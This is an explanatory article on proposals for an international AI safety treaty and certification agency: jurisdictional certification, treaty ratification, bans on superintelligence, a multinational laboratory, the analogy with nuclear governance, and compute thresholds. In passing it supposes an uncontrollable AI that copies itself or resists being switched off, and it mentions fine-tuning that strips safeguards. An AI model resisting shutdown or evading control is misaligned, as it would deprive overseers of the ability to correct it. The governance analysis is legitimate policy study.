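# An International Convention and Agency to Certify the Safety of AI

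## What the proposals are and the terms they use

Lawyers, researchers and, more recently, heads of government have proposed an international convention, or treaty, under which states would accept common duties to keep the most capable AI systems safe. Many versions add an international agency, which would set safety standards and check that each state applies them, and a national body in each state, which would write the detailed rules and decide whether a developer may build or sell a particular system. Neither the convention nor the agency exists as of December 2026, but the idea is about a decade old and there are many drafts, including a 2017 model convention on robotics.

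The proposals use different names for roughly the same institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals made since 2023, lists an "international AI safety agency" (from the campaign group PauseAI), an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission and an International AI Organization. One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it did not set up a body to certify AI systems.

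### Frontier models and training compute

The proposals concentrate on frontier models, a term that usually means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead defines them as general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. Under this definition, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains a frontier model even after better models appear and it no longer counts as one in the usual sense. This definition is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is hard to apply before a model exists, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities.

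Most drafts therefore fall back on training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. Training is the process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, though researchers have only observed this pattern and it isn't guaranteed to hold. Scholefield and colleagues describe compute as a first filter, in which only models above some threshold get a close look.

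Trager and colleagues suggest, as examples, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for models and one of 1,000 specialised chips for data centres. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (an assumed but realistic rate for 2023 hardware), 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The smallest data centre covered by the rules could therefore train the smallest covered model in about a month. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the compute threshold over time because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute.

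### One model's path through the system

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a country that has joined a scheme like the one Trager and colleagues propose. The company deals only with its national body. It needs two licences, one for the firm and one for the model. To get the firm's licence, it must show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past. Before training starts, it sends the national body a description of the training method, data and hardware, and either the company or an outside evaluator assesses the risks the model could pose to society.

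The data centre needs its own licence. It may not provide computing power to unlicensed firms or for unlicensed projects, and it must account for the chips it buys and report when a customer trains a frontier model. The national body therefore receives reports on the same training run from both the developer and the data centre. It should also be able to confirm by technical means that the run took place on the hardware the developer declared. Once the model is in use, the national body can still require measures against, for instance, theft of the weights or harmful kinds of fine-tuning, which is extra training that can remove a model's safeguards.

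The agency would certify a country's whole system of AI oversight rather than examine AI models itself, an arrangement that Trager and colleagues call jurisdictional certification. To be certified, a country would need statutes that contain the international standards and officials with the capacity to enforce them reliably. Other states would put pressure on uncertified countries by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries, and they might also refuse to sell them chips.

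A developer's foreign sales therefore depend on the competence of its government. If a country fails its audit, all its companies lose export markets, including the careful ones. A careless company in a certified country can keep selling abroad until its national regulator catches it. In return, according to Trager and colleagues, states with leading laboratories need not open them to an international organisation through which rivals might learn industrial secrets, and a domestic regulator can respond quickly to a violation. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to models that a state builds for its army or intelligence services.

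Other drafts arrange the levels differently. Scholefield and colleagues would give oversight to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The network could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. Even Trager and colleagues would let their agency monitor firms directly, as a service to states that lack the staff to do it.

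Two existing organisations are the models for most of these designs. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), established by a 1944 convention, helps governments develop standards that they then write into their own rules, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It audits how well its 193 member states oversee aviation, but it does not audit airlines or airports. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, develops nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to verify that states keep their promises to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

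### Standard, audit, certificate, licence

Discussions of AI often use "standard", "audit", "certificate" and "licence" interchangeably, though they name separate steps. A standard is a written statement of the requirements a product, company or state should meet. An audit is a separate check of whether it meets them. A certificate is a formal finding that it does, made by a body with the authority to do so. A licence is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it.

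Trager and colleagues use forestry to show how the parts fit together. The Forest Stewardship Council writes standards for sustainable forestry. More than forty separate organisations audit forestry companies against those standards and issue certificates. Another organisation audits the auditors, which is called accreditation. A certificate helps a company get a better price for its wood, but the company can legally sell wood without one. By contrast, a pilot may not fly an airliner without a licence. ICAO writes the international standards for pilot licences, and each state's aviation authority issues the licences. A law can also combine the two by making a certificate a condition of getting a licence.

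A certificate is valuable because it gives buyers or neighbouring states information they cannot get for themselves. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) treats certification as a remedy for this gap in information between AI developers and everyone else, and warns of two common ways in which it fails. A company may display the certificate without having put the required practices in place, or it may follow every requirement and the scheme may still not achieve its founders' goals because the requirements were wrong. Much also depends on who issues the certificate. Some of the AI schemes reviewed in the paper let developers certify themselves, and others required a third party. Since the technology changes quickly, the paper advises building a scheme around criteria that last, such as ethics training for developers, and revising the technical criteria as needed.

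Frontier models pose a further difficulty for certification. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI safety institute that evaluations, the tests that probe what a model can do, could not yet give confident assurance that a system is safe. A certificate based on these tests is evidence that a developer or model met a particular standard on a particular day, which is a weaker claim than "certified safe" suggests.

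### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for making treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference normally takes a two-thirds vote. States then sign it. If the treaty calls for ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty; the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signing as an expression of willingness to continue with the process. However, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that had signed a convention on AI could put off creating its national body, but it would have a weak legal case if it meanwhile sponsored the kind of project the convention was meant to prevent.

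A state ratifies a treaty by giving its binding consent. In a treaty with many members, it usually does this by depositing a formal document with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Between signing and ratifying, the government can obtain approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires, which for AI would include a law to set up a national body. If the treaty allows it, a state that never signed can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

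Even then the treaty may not bind anyone yet. It enters into force on the terms set in its own text, often after a certain number of ratifications. If the text sets no terms, every negotiating state has to consent first. The Vienna Convention itself dates from May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. The IAEA's founding statute took much less time. A UN conference approved it in 1956, and President Eisenhower ratified it for the United States on 29 July 1957, which the IAEA's *History* gives as the agency's official birth date.

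Once the treaty is in force, a state that has ratified it is a state party. It must carry out its treaty duties in good faith and may not use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. When signing or ratifying, however, a state may attach a reservation, a statement that exempts it from a particular clause, unless the treaty forbids the reservation or it is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. An AI convention meant to make every member accept audits should therefore forbid reservations to the audit clause.

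A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a country that is home to leading AI developers could stay outside the convention and have no obligations under it. Trager and colleagues propose trade restrictions to address this problem. They point out that their scheme does not need a treaty to grant the agency special powers, because the wish to sell in certified markets would give governments a reason to comply. The convention would normally apply to companies only through the law of the country in which they work.

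Some lawyers would rather start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols, which bind only the states that join them. The UN's climate convention is one example. According to a summary by Scholefield and colleagues, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos favour this form for AI because it can include firm duties where states agree and looser ones where the science or politics is unsettled.

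### An early statement of the idea

In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, the Canadian lawyers Castel and Castel (2016) asked what international law could do about superintelligence, meaning machines that far outperform people in practically every field. They thought states were unlikely to prohibit it, since attempts to block research had failed before and powerful states such as the United States, China and Russia would want the economic advantage for themselves. They also thought conventions restricting research in each country would be hard to monitor. They preferred that all members of the United Nations develop the technology together, as groups of states had done with the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project, partly because a joint project would lower the risk of conflict between states with rival machines. They admitted that agreement can be difficult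 among states that are not all allies.

They also wanted the law to treat superintelligence as the common heritage of mankind. The phrase comes from the law of the sea, under which no state or company may appropriate the deep seabed and its use must benefit everyone. Public bodies and companies could work on superintelligence for peaceful purposes, but only under licence from an international authority and under its control. The authority would license developers directly, without the national body that comes between them in Trager and colleagues' proposal.

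Castel and Castel doubted that inspection would work for autonomous weapons. They wrote that practically any engineer with a personal computer could secretly develop the necessary hardware and software for a state. States could borrow the methods they use against nuclear proliferation, but the Castels doubted that these would stop a cheat from gaining a decisive advantage. Their worry now applies less to training a frontier model, which takes thousands of specialised chips that are much easier to find than a lone engineer. Running a finished model takes far fewer, so a stolen or copied one could still escape notice as they feared. The same objection applies to their own proposal, because the article does not explain how the licensing authority would find people working without a licence.

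In 2016 the Castels acknowledged that superintelligence might not be an absolute priority compared with nuclear weapons and climate change. As of December 2026 no agency certifies AI internationally yet, but several governments now want states to consider one. In September, leaders from some twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, which asks UN members to explore creating an international institution. In November the UN Secretary-General urged states to put safeguards in place within a year, as Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

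## Choosing what the agency should do

A convention's drafters must settle the agency's job first, because its powers, staff and budget depend on it. Published proposals range from an office that collects evidence to a laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced research, and some lawyers would create no general AI agency. Much of the disagreement is about when the danger arises. An agency concerned only with products that harm their users can wait to check a model until a company wants to sell it, but that is too late if the model might become dangerous while it is still in training.

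### Coordinating without licensing

Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argue for a modest mandate. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. Their International Artificial Intelligence Agency would maintain a shared evidence base and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also give governments a trusted forum for exchanging information about frontier risks and help them build up their regulators, but it would not license every model.

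Chesterman and Hall start from the fact that AI companies, models and harms cross borders, but most states lack the capacity to regulate frontier models meaningfully. Those states will import rules and tools that others designed without them. The richer countries' testing institutes already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and an agency could make that work permanent and open it to all other countries. They would not wait for a universal treaty. A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies could begin, with momentum from countries such as Britain, India and Japan. Chesterman and Hall regard the United States and China as indispensable in the long run but would not delay the start for either.

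An earlier proposal, Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), gives a better idea of the daily work. It describes a Global AI Observatory that would keep four registries, covering harmful incidents, new and expected applications, each system's history of tests and updates, and the origins of data, code and models. Before buying a diagnostic system, a health ministry with no AI evaluators of its own could look up how the system had performed in other countries.

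The agency Chesterman and Hall propose would have no authority over leading AI companies, even though they complain that these companies resist meaningful constraints and write that voluntary commitments cannot substitute for public authority. A developer could refuse a test, or release a model after a bad result, and the agency could do little except publish the fact. Chesterman and Hall answer that the agency would be a beginning and would strengthen the national regulators who do have legal powers.

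Nuclear history partly supports this answer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts that the IAEA had existed for eleven years when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 strengthened its role. The NPT's negotiators could assign inspections to a body that already had staff and experience. But France and China both tested their first nuclear weapons during those eleven years, so starting small is risky if the technology moves faster than the institution.

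### Approving products for the market

In *Securing a peaceful, sustainable, and humane future*, Peter Kirchschlaeger (2024), an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, proposes an International Data-Based Systems Agency at the United Nations. He prefers "data-based systems" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks the usual term implies an intelligence that machines lack. The agency would promote technical cooperation and supervise the field. It would also be "responsible for access to market approval", so it could refuse to let a product be sold. It would assess whether systems respect human rights throughout their life cycle. A product that manipulated its users or violated their privacy could therefore fail, even if it posed no risk of catastrophe.

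One body would check a system before it could hurt anyone, and people in countries without a competent regulator would get the same protection as everyone else. Companies would also face one set of rules instead of many. Kirchschlaeger argues that precise and strictly enforced regulation can be good for business, and he cites the IAEA as an "institution with teeth" that has let nuclear technology develop while protecting people from its dangers.

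He lists prominent supporters, among them Pope Francis, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the Elders, a group of former world leaders, but they support something looser than an agency that approves products. In the statement he quotes, the Elders asked for a treaty to create an AI safety agency modelled on nuclear institutions, and António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an agency "inspired by" the IAEA. Neither statement mentions such approval.

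The IAEA does not approve products either; national regulators license reactors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the IAEA's inspectors report to its board, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, and that only the Council can impose sanctions. Kirchschlaeger's agency would therefore need much stronger powers than the IAEA, its model, and a weak legal basis would make them hard to get. He would establish the agency through a UN resolution adopting its statute. General Assembly resolutions generally do not bind states, so each government would still have to ratify the statute or pass a law giving the agency's decisions effect in its own market.

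The number of products is also a problem for a single global approver. In a 2024 policy brief for T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advises the G20, Shamira Ahmed and Kirchschlaeger rejected a panel of experts like the one on climate change because they thought it would lack legal authority. They also rejected the aviation model because aviation is a self-contained industry, whereas AI is used in all industries. They are right about aviation, but AI's breadth is also a reason not to have a single global approver, which would have to examine software for banks, hospitals, schools and phones, much of which changes every few weeks.

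Kirchschlaeger can reply that national regulators would share the work. In his text the agency partners with them, and his article for Project Syndicate, *AI Needs UN Oversight*, gives it only the authority to "help determine" market approval. National bodies could then examine most products while the agency wrote the standard and checked their work. This arrangement comes close to the certification of states that Trager and colleagues propose. It would make the job manageable, but it would not help with a model that is dangerous before anyone sells it. A thief could steal the weights before the model reaches the market, or a company could use the model only for its own research and never ask for approval.

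### Prohibiting superintelligence

People who want a ban believe that no one could control superintelligence once it existed, so the only safe time to act is before it is built. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes that developers do not understand how their models work inside and that AI's capabilities are growing much faster than research into controlling them. Miotti argues that even if one scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from building a system without it, and that a ban in one country would fail for the same reason. In September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

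In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), former British Defence Secretary Des Browne compares developing superintelligence with the first nuclear test. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculation, found that this was extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead. Browne argues that leading AI scientists have no comparable calculation showing that the risk from superintelligence is negligible. They warn that no method of controlling it is in sight.

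The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of extinction from AI, has published the most detailed plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous research until it can proceed safely, while people keep access to current, safe applications. The institute's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, shows what an agency would do under such an agreement.

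The draft defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that capability, and nobody knows how close AI is to reaching it. The draft therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and it applies this ban through limits on training compute and research. Some models from 2025 exceed the compute limits. The agency would revise the limits, monitor large groups of AI chips, and pause even permitted training runs if it saw worrying capabilities. It could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Anyone who broke the limits without its authorisation would count as trying to build superintelligence.

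Treaties have banned weapons in advance, and the draft cites the protocol against blinding laser weapons as an example. But its annotations acknowledge that the protocol was not written to prevent people from building such lasers by accident. A ban on superintelligence would also have to prevent accidental development, which is why the proposed ban covers so much ordinary research.

A ban also needs a way to end. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Browne and hundreds of other public figures signed, would keep the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action*. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. According to the Marketing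 AI Institute, he argues that a ban would end up requiring an official institution in which to build superintelligence.

Browne's own example suggests that Ball's question can be answered in principle. Before exploding a bomb, the physicists satisfied themselves that it would not ignite the atmosphere. They could do this because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions, but no comparable theory yet predicts what a trained neural network will do. Supporters of a ban can reply that this gap is the reason for a ban. The draft treaty allows safety evaluations and research on alignment, the work of making an AI's aims match people's. But if the theory never comes, the condition for lifting the ban may never be met, and a temporary prohibition would become permanent. That would be a serious loss to people who expect great benefits from superintelligence.

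### Putting the research in one laboratory

In 2016, Castel and Castel hoped that states would develop superintelligence together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) designed an institution for a similar purpose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most tasks.) Their consortium would run the only facility in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, with a moratorium on such training everywhere else. Member states would order cloud-computing providers to refuse larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would be easy to do domestically because those providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. It works less well for a developer that owns its data centres.

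The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as the largest of 2023 and try to redesign them so that researchers could understand them and know their limits. It would move on to more capable models only after proving the earlier design safe, and would pause if the proof failed. Its first products would be scientific results, for example in medicine, which it could share with every member at almost no extra cost.

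The main argument for MAGIC is that a laboratory without rivals could use a safer design even if it cost more or performed worse. Researchers call this penalty a safety tax, and a company that accepts it loses ground to one that does not. Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that testing a finished model is not enough, because a system might improve rapidly during training and someone must be able to abort the run. *Taking control* (2023), which combines MAGIC with a global cap on compute, adds that a single public project would put the most dangerous research under democratic oversight.

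Ball draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Governments would own the consortium. They already have armies, police and a monopoly on legitimate violence, and they would also control the most powerful technology ever made. This sounds to him like "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". The MAGIC paper promises that all members would share the benefits and that any country could join. It says little about what would happen if the host country seized the laboratory or if the most powerful members agreed to use it against the rest.

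MAGIC might also struggle to keep its research secret. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which they say the United States kept secret although about 130,000 people worked on it. Soviet spies still infiltrated it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a study by Toby Ord, who concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. A leak from MAGIC could be especially harmful because its researchers might discover how to get the same performance from smaller models, and anyone who applied that method to the largest models could make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

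That keeps most members out of the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that openness conflicts with security, and suggest that many states join the moratorium while few people do the most advanced research. The Baruch Plan, a similar arrangement that the United States proposed to the UN in 1946, would have given an international organisation a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. A neutral site might help, and the MAGIC paper suggests Singapore. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores a laboratory that the United States would run with its allies and companies, leaving agreements with adversaries for the last phase. This laboratory would be easier to start, but the main rivalry would remain until that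 phase.

### Relying on national law and existing bodies

A general agency may be the wrong instrument for a technology with so many uses. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an article in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, compares AI with earlier technologies and examines which of the problems AI creates need an international solution. It recommends a separate, targeted regime for each of these problems, using armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, as its example. A narrow subject gives governments less to bargain over, so they are more likely to agree on something useful soon. The article is sceptical of a general treaty on AI, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would fit its approach well.

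National regulators and existing organisations would do the rest of the work. The Carnegie Council noted in 2023 that a new global body would take time, and suggested that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's human rights office develop some of the functions together. National regulators have the advantage that their decisions are already legally binding. Hatz found the research on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic, because it can adapt methods that work in nuclear power and aviation. One such method, affirmative safety, requires developers to show that a risk stays below a set level before they may proceed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that even Altman has at times suggested a domestic model, an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants.

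Chesterman and Hall reply that national rules are necessary but not sufficient. The main jurisdictions are moving in different directions, and most countries have no regulator that could assess a frontier model. Defenders of national law can answer that foreign companies will meet a country's rules in order to sell in its market, if that market is large. This is persuasive for products, but market access gives a country no leverage over a laboratory abroad that trains a dangerous model and does not care about selling it. Someone who thinks such a laboratory is the main danger will want an agreement that also covers the country where it operates.

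### How well the nuclear comparison holds

The proposals for market approval, a ban and a shared laboratory all draw on nuclear history, so their critics have challenged the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that the two technologies are too different for the model to work well. The non-proliferation specialist Ian Stewart reached a similar view in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023).

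The most serious problem is measurement. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and radioactive, and an inspector can weigh the stock and compare it with the records. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Unless designers solve this problem, an "IAEA for AI" would lack the measurements that make the original's findings credible. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, went further and called verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible, as Lenta.ru reported in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

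The usual answer is to count chips instead. Belfield argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage similarly notes that there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC needs. The data centres are also hard to hide. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large one in the United Arab Emirates. Kozyulin's "practically impossible" is therefore too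 strong for large training runs on current hardware.

It is closer to the truth for models that already exist. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make as many more copies as he likes. One of the main works on controlling chips, included in Hatz's review, acknowledges that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel and that chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation. The comparison may also weaken with time. Belfield says his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary. Miotti thinks this could happen within a few years and treats it as a reason to hurry, but it is equally a reason to doubt that an agency that relies on counting chips would work for long.

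AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology. Inspectors can usually distinguish peaceful uses of nuclear technology from weapons work, since reactor fuel is typically much less enriched than the uranium in a bomb. But the same AI model can find software flaws for people who repair them and for people who exploit them. Belfield avoids some of this difficulty by covering only frontier training, which involves five to ten large companies. Kirchschlaeger can't avoid it, because he wants his agency to cover data-based systems in general.

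Governments can make private companies comply with a treaty. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that required American companies to comply. This precedent, which the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It cites, weakens critics' further objection that private companies lead in AI, whereas states ran the early nuclear programmes. Private ownership might make agreement easier. Chesterman and Hall argue that the central problem is between governments and companies rather than between East and West, since every state is struggling with technology that private firms develop with little public oversight.

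The politics are less encouraging. After Hiroshima, every government knew what an atomic bomb could do, and no comparable event has produced agreement about AI. Even then, the Baruch Plan failed. One of Hatz's authors argues that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the bargain that the treaty also required, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament. The five permanent members of the Security Council still have their weapons, and other states still resent it. A convention that let American and Chinese laboratories keep the most capable models while everyone else stopped would invite the same complaint.

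Finally, nuclear governance has worked only partly. Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings on Iran, yet Iran was bombed anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived those four failures, but if a single superintelligence is comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, as the draft treaty's annotations hold, a ban would have to do better than the NPT has. This is the hardest point for those who want a prohibition. Browne's remark that a nuclear weapon is an instrument rather than an agent makes it harder, because a weapon does not copy itself or resist being switched off.

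Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and thinks the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, examples of failed plans to avoid, and evidence that serious people once considered very ambitious plans. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but not to copy the IAEA. The comparison is strongest for an agency that monitors large concentrations of chips and weakest for one that approves products.

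| Mandate | Danger it answers | Powers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | Governments do not know what frontier models can do, and most lack the staff to find out | Access to test results and incident reports; money to train regulators |
| Approve products | Companies sell systems that injure people or violate their rights | Examination before sale; legal force for its refusals in every member's market; enough experts, or national bodies to share the work |
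| Prohibit superintelligence | Someone builds a system that nobody can control | Setting limits on training and research; tracking chips, inspecting data centres and halting training runs; support from states against violators |
| Run one laboratory | Competing developers neglect safety to stay ahead | A moratorium on everyone else, with the means to enforce it; funds, staff and security for the laboratory; rules for sharing its results |
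| Create no general agency | Specific harms that governments already recognise, such as those from autonomous weapons | National powers to license and punish; a separate narrow treaty where national law is not enough |

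## Deciding which AI systems need a certificate

Which AI systems need a certificate depends largely on the convention's purpose, because an agency that approves products would deal with very different systems from one that prohibits superintelligence. The convention still needs a test that a company can apply to its own project, preferably before the project starts. The main candidates are the compute used to train a model, the number of chips in one place, what the finished model can do, what people will use it for, and whether it controls a robot. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between the quality that deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure.

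### What each line catches and misses

A limit on training compute lets a regulator ask for a risk assessment before a training run starts, as Belfield notes, and companies below the limit have no extra work. Each frontier developer makes only one or two runs above it a year. But compute is a poor measure of danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data and new model designs among the ways to get more capability without more compute. A compute limit would miss a small model built for work on pathogens, which could be more dangerous than a large chatbot.

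A limit on chip clusters applies to equipment, so it covers a data centre whatever its owner runs there. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, applied to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Scher and colleagues would set the limit some 6,000 times lower, monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A limit that low would include universities and film studios that train nothing dangerous. Any cluster limit also misses chips spread over many sites, unless the rules count chips that work together over a network, as Scher and colleagues' definition does.

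Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, and they limit compute only because capability is hard to predict. A regulator can test a model's capabilities only after it has been trained, so testing is more useful for deciding whether a model may be sold or released than whether it may be trained. Testing can also identify small models that are dangerous, but no regulator can test every model, so it needs another way to choose which ones to test.

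Intended use is a good criterion for deciding which AI products need a certificate. Software that reads X-rays or ranks job applicants can hurt people even if it uses very little compute, and the harm depends on where it is used. An agency like Kirchschlaeger's would need a criterion of this kind. However, a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its developer's description does not bind the people who adapt it. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead exempts some systems based on their use, such as those for medicine and self-driving cars. This would give developers a reason to present a general model as a medical one, so the agency should examine the training data and test results before it grants an exemption.

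Requiring certificates for robots would cover machines that can crush or strike people, however little compute they need, and an inspector can see whether there is a machine. The rule would not cover software that does harm through a network. It is also hard to apply when a robot takes instructions from a model in a distant data centre, because the developer can replace that model overnight and change how the robot behaves. A robot's certificate should therefore name the software version and lapse after a major change. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) includes an "embodied robot" in its definition of AI, but the draft's numerical limits depend on compute alone, so most factory robots would fall below them.

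### Estimating training compute

For most language models, training compute is about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, counted each time the model goes through them. *Estimation*, by the research institute Epoch AI, derives the six from the operations needed per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

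DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, makes a good example because its developer published both numbers. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its design is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. DeepSeek gives 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens. The estimate is

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

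Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters, the formula would give 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times too much, so a treaty that used the formula would have to specify active parameters. The estimate also leaves out post-training, the training that developers do after the main run. If that added just over 6 percent, the total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

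Outsiders often cannot settle such close cases. Even estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models that it believed had reached 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. A legal limit therefore has to rely on the developer's own records, which the agency would need some way to check.

The drafters must also define what counts as an operation. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training with shorter numbers, which are faster to process. Read literally, that definition could leave out most of a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

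### The limits in two draft treaties

Both drafts ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but they differ on almost everything else.

| | Miotti (2023) | Scher and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new models | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Permitted under supervision | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | No separate limit | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
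| Use of existing models above the limit | Banned | Allowed |
| Chips outside monitored sites | States report "large concentrations"; no number | Up to 16 H100-equivalents |

The rule on existing models would matter most to the public. Miotti's draft prohibits possessing or using any system above the limit. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above that limit, so people would have to give up GPT-4 and nearly every leading model since. Scher and colleagues propose stopping new training but letting people keep the models they have.

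Current large models far exceed the limit. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about nine times as much compute as the limit allows. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2026, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the limit. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run of 2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But the trend may not hold for every new model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI made each generation about a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5.

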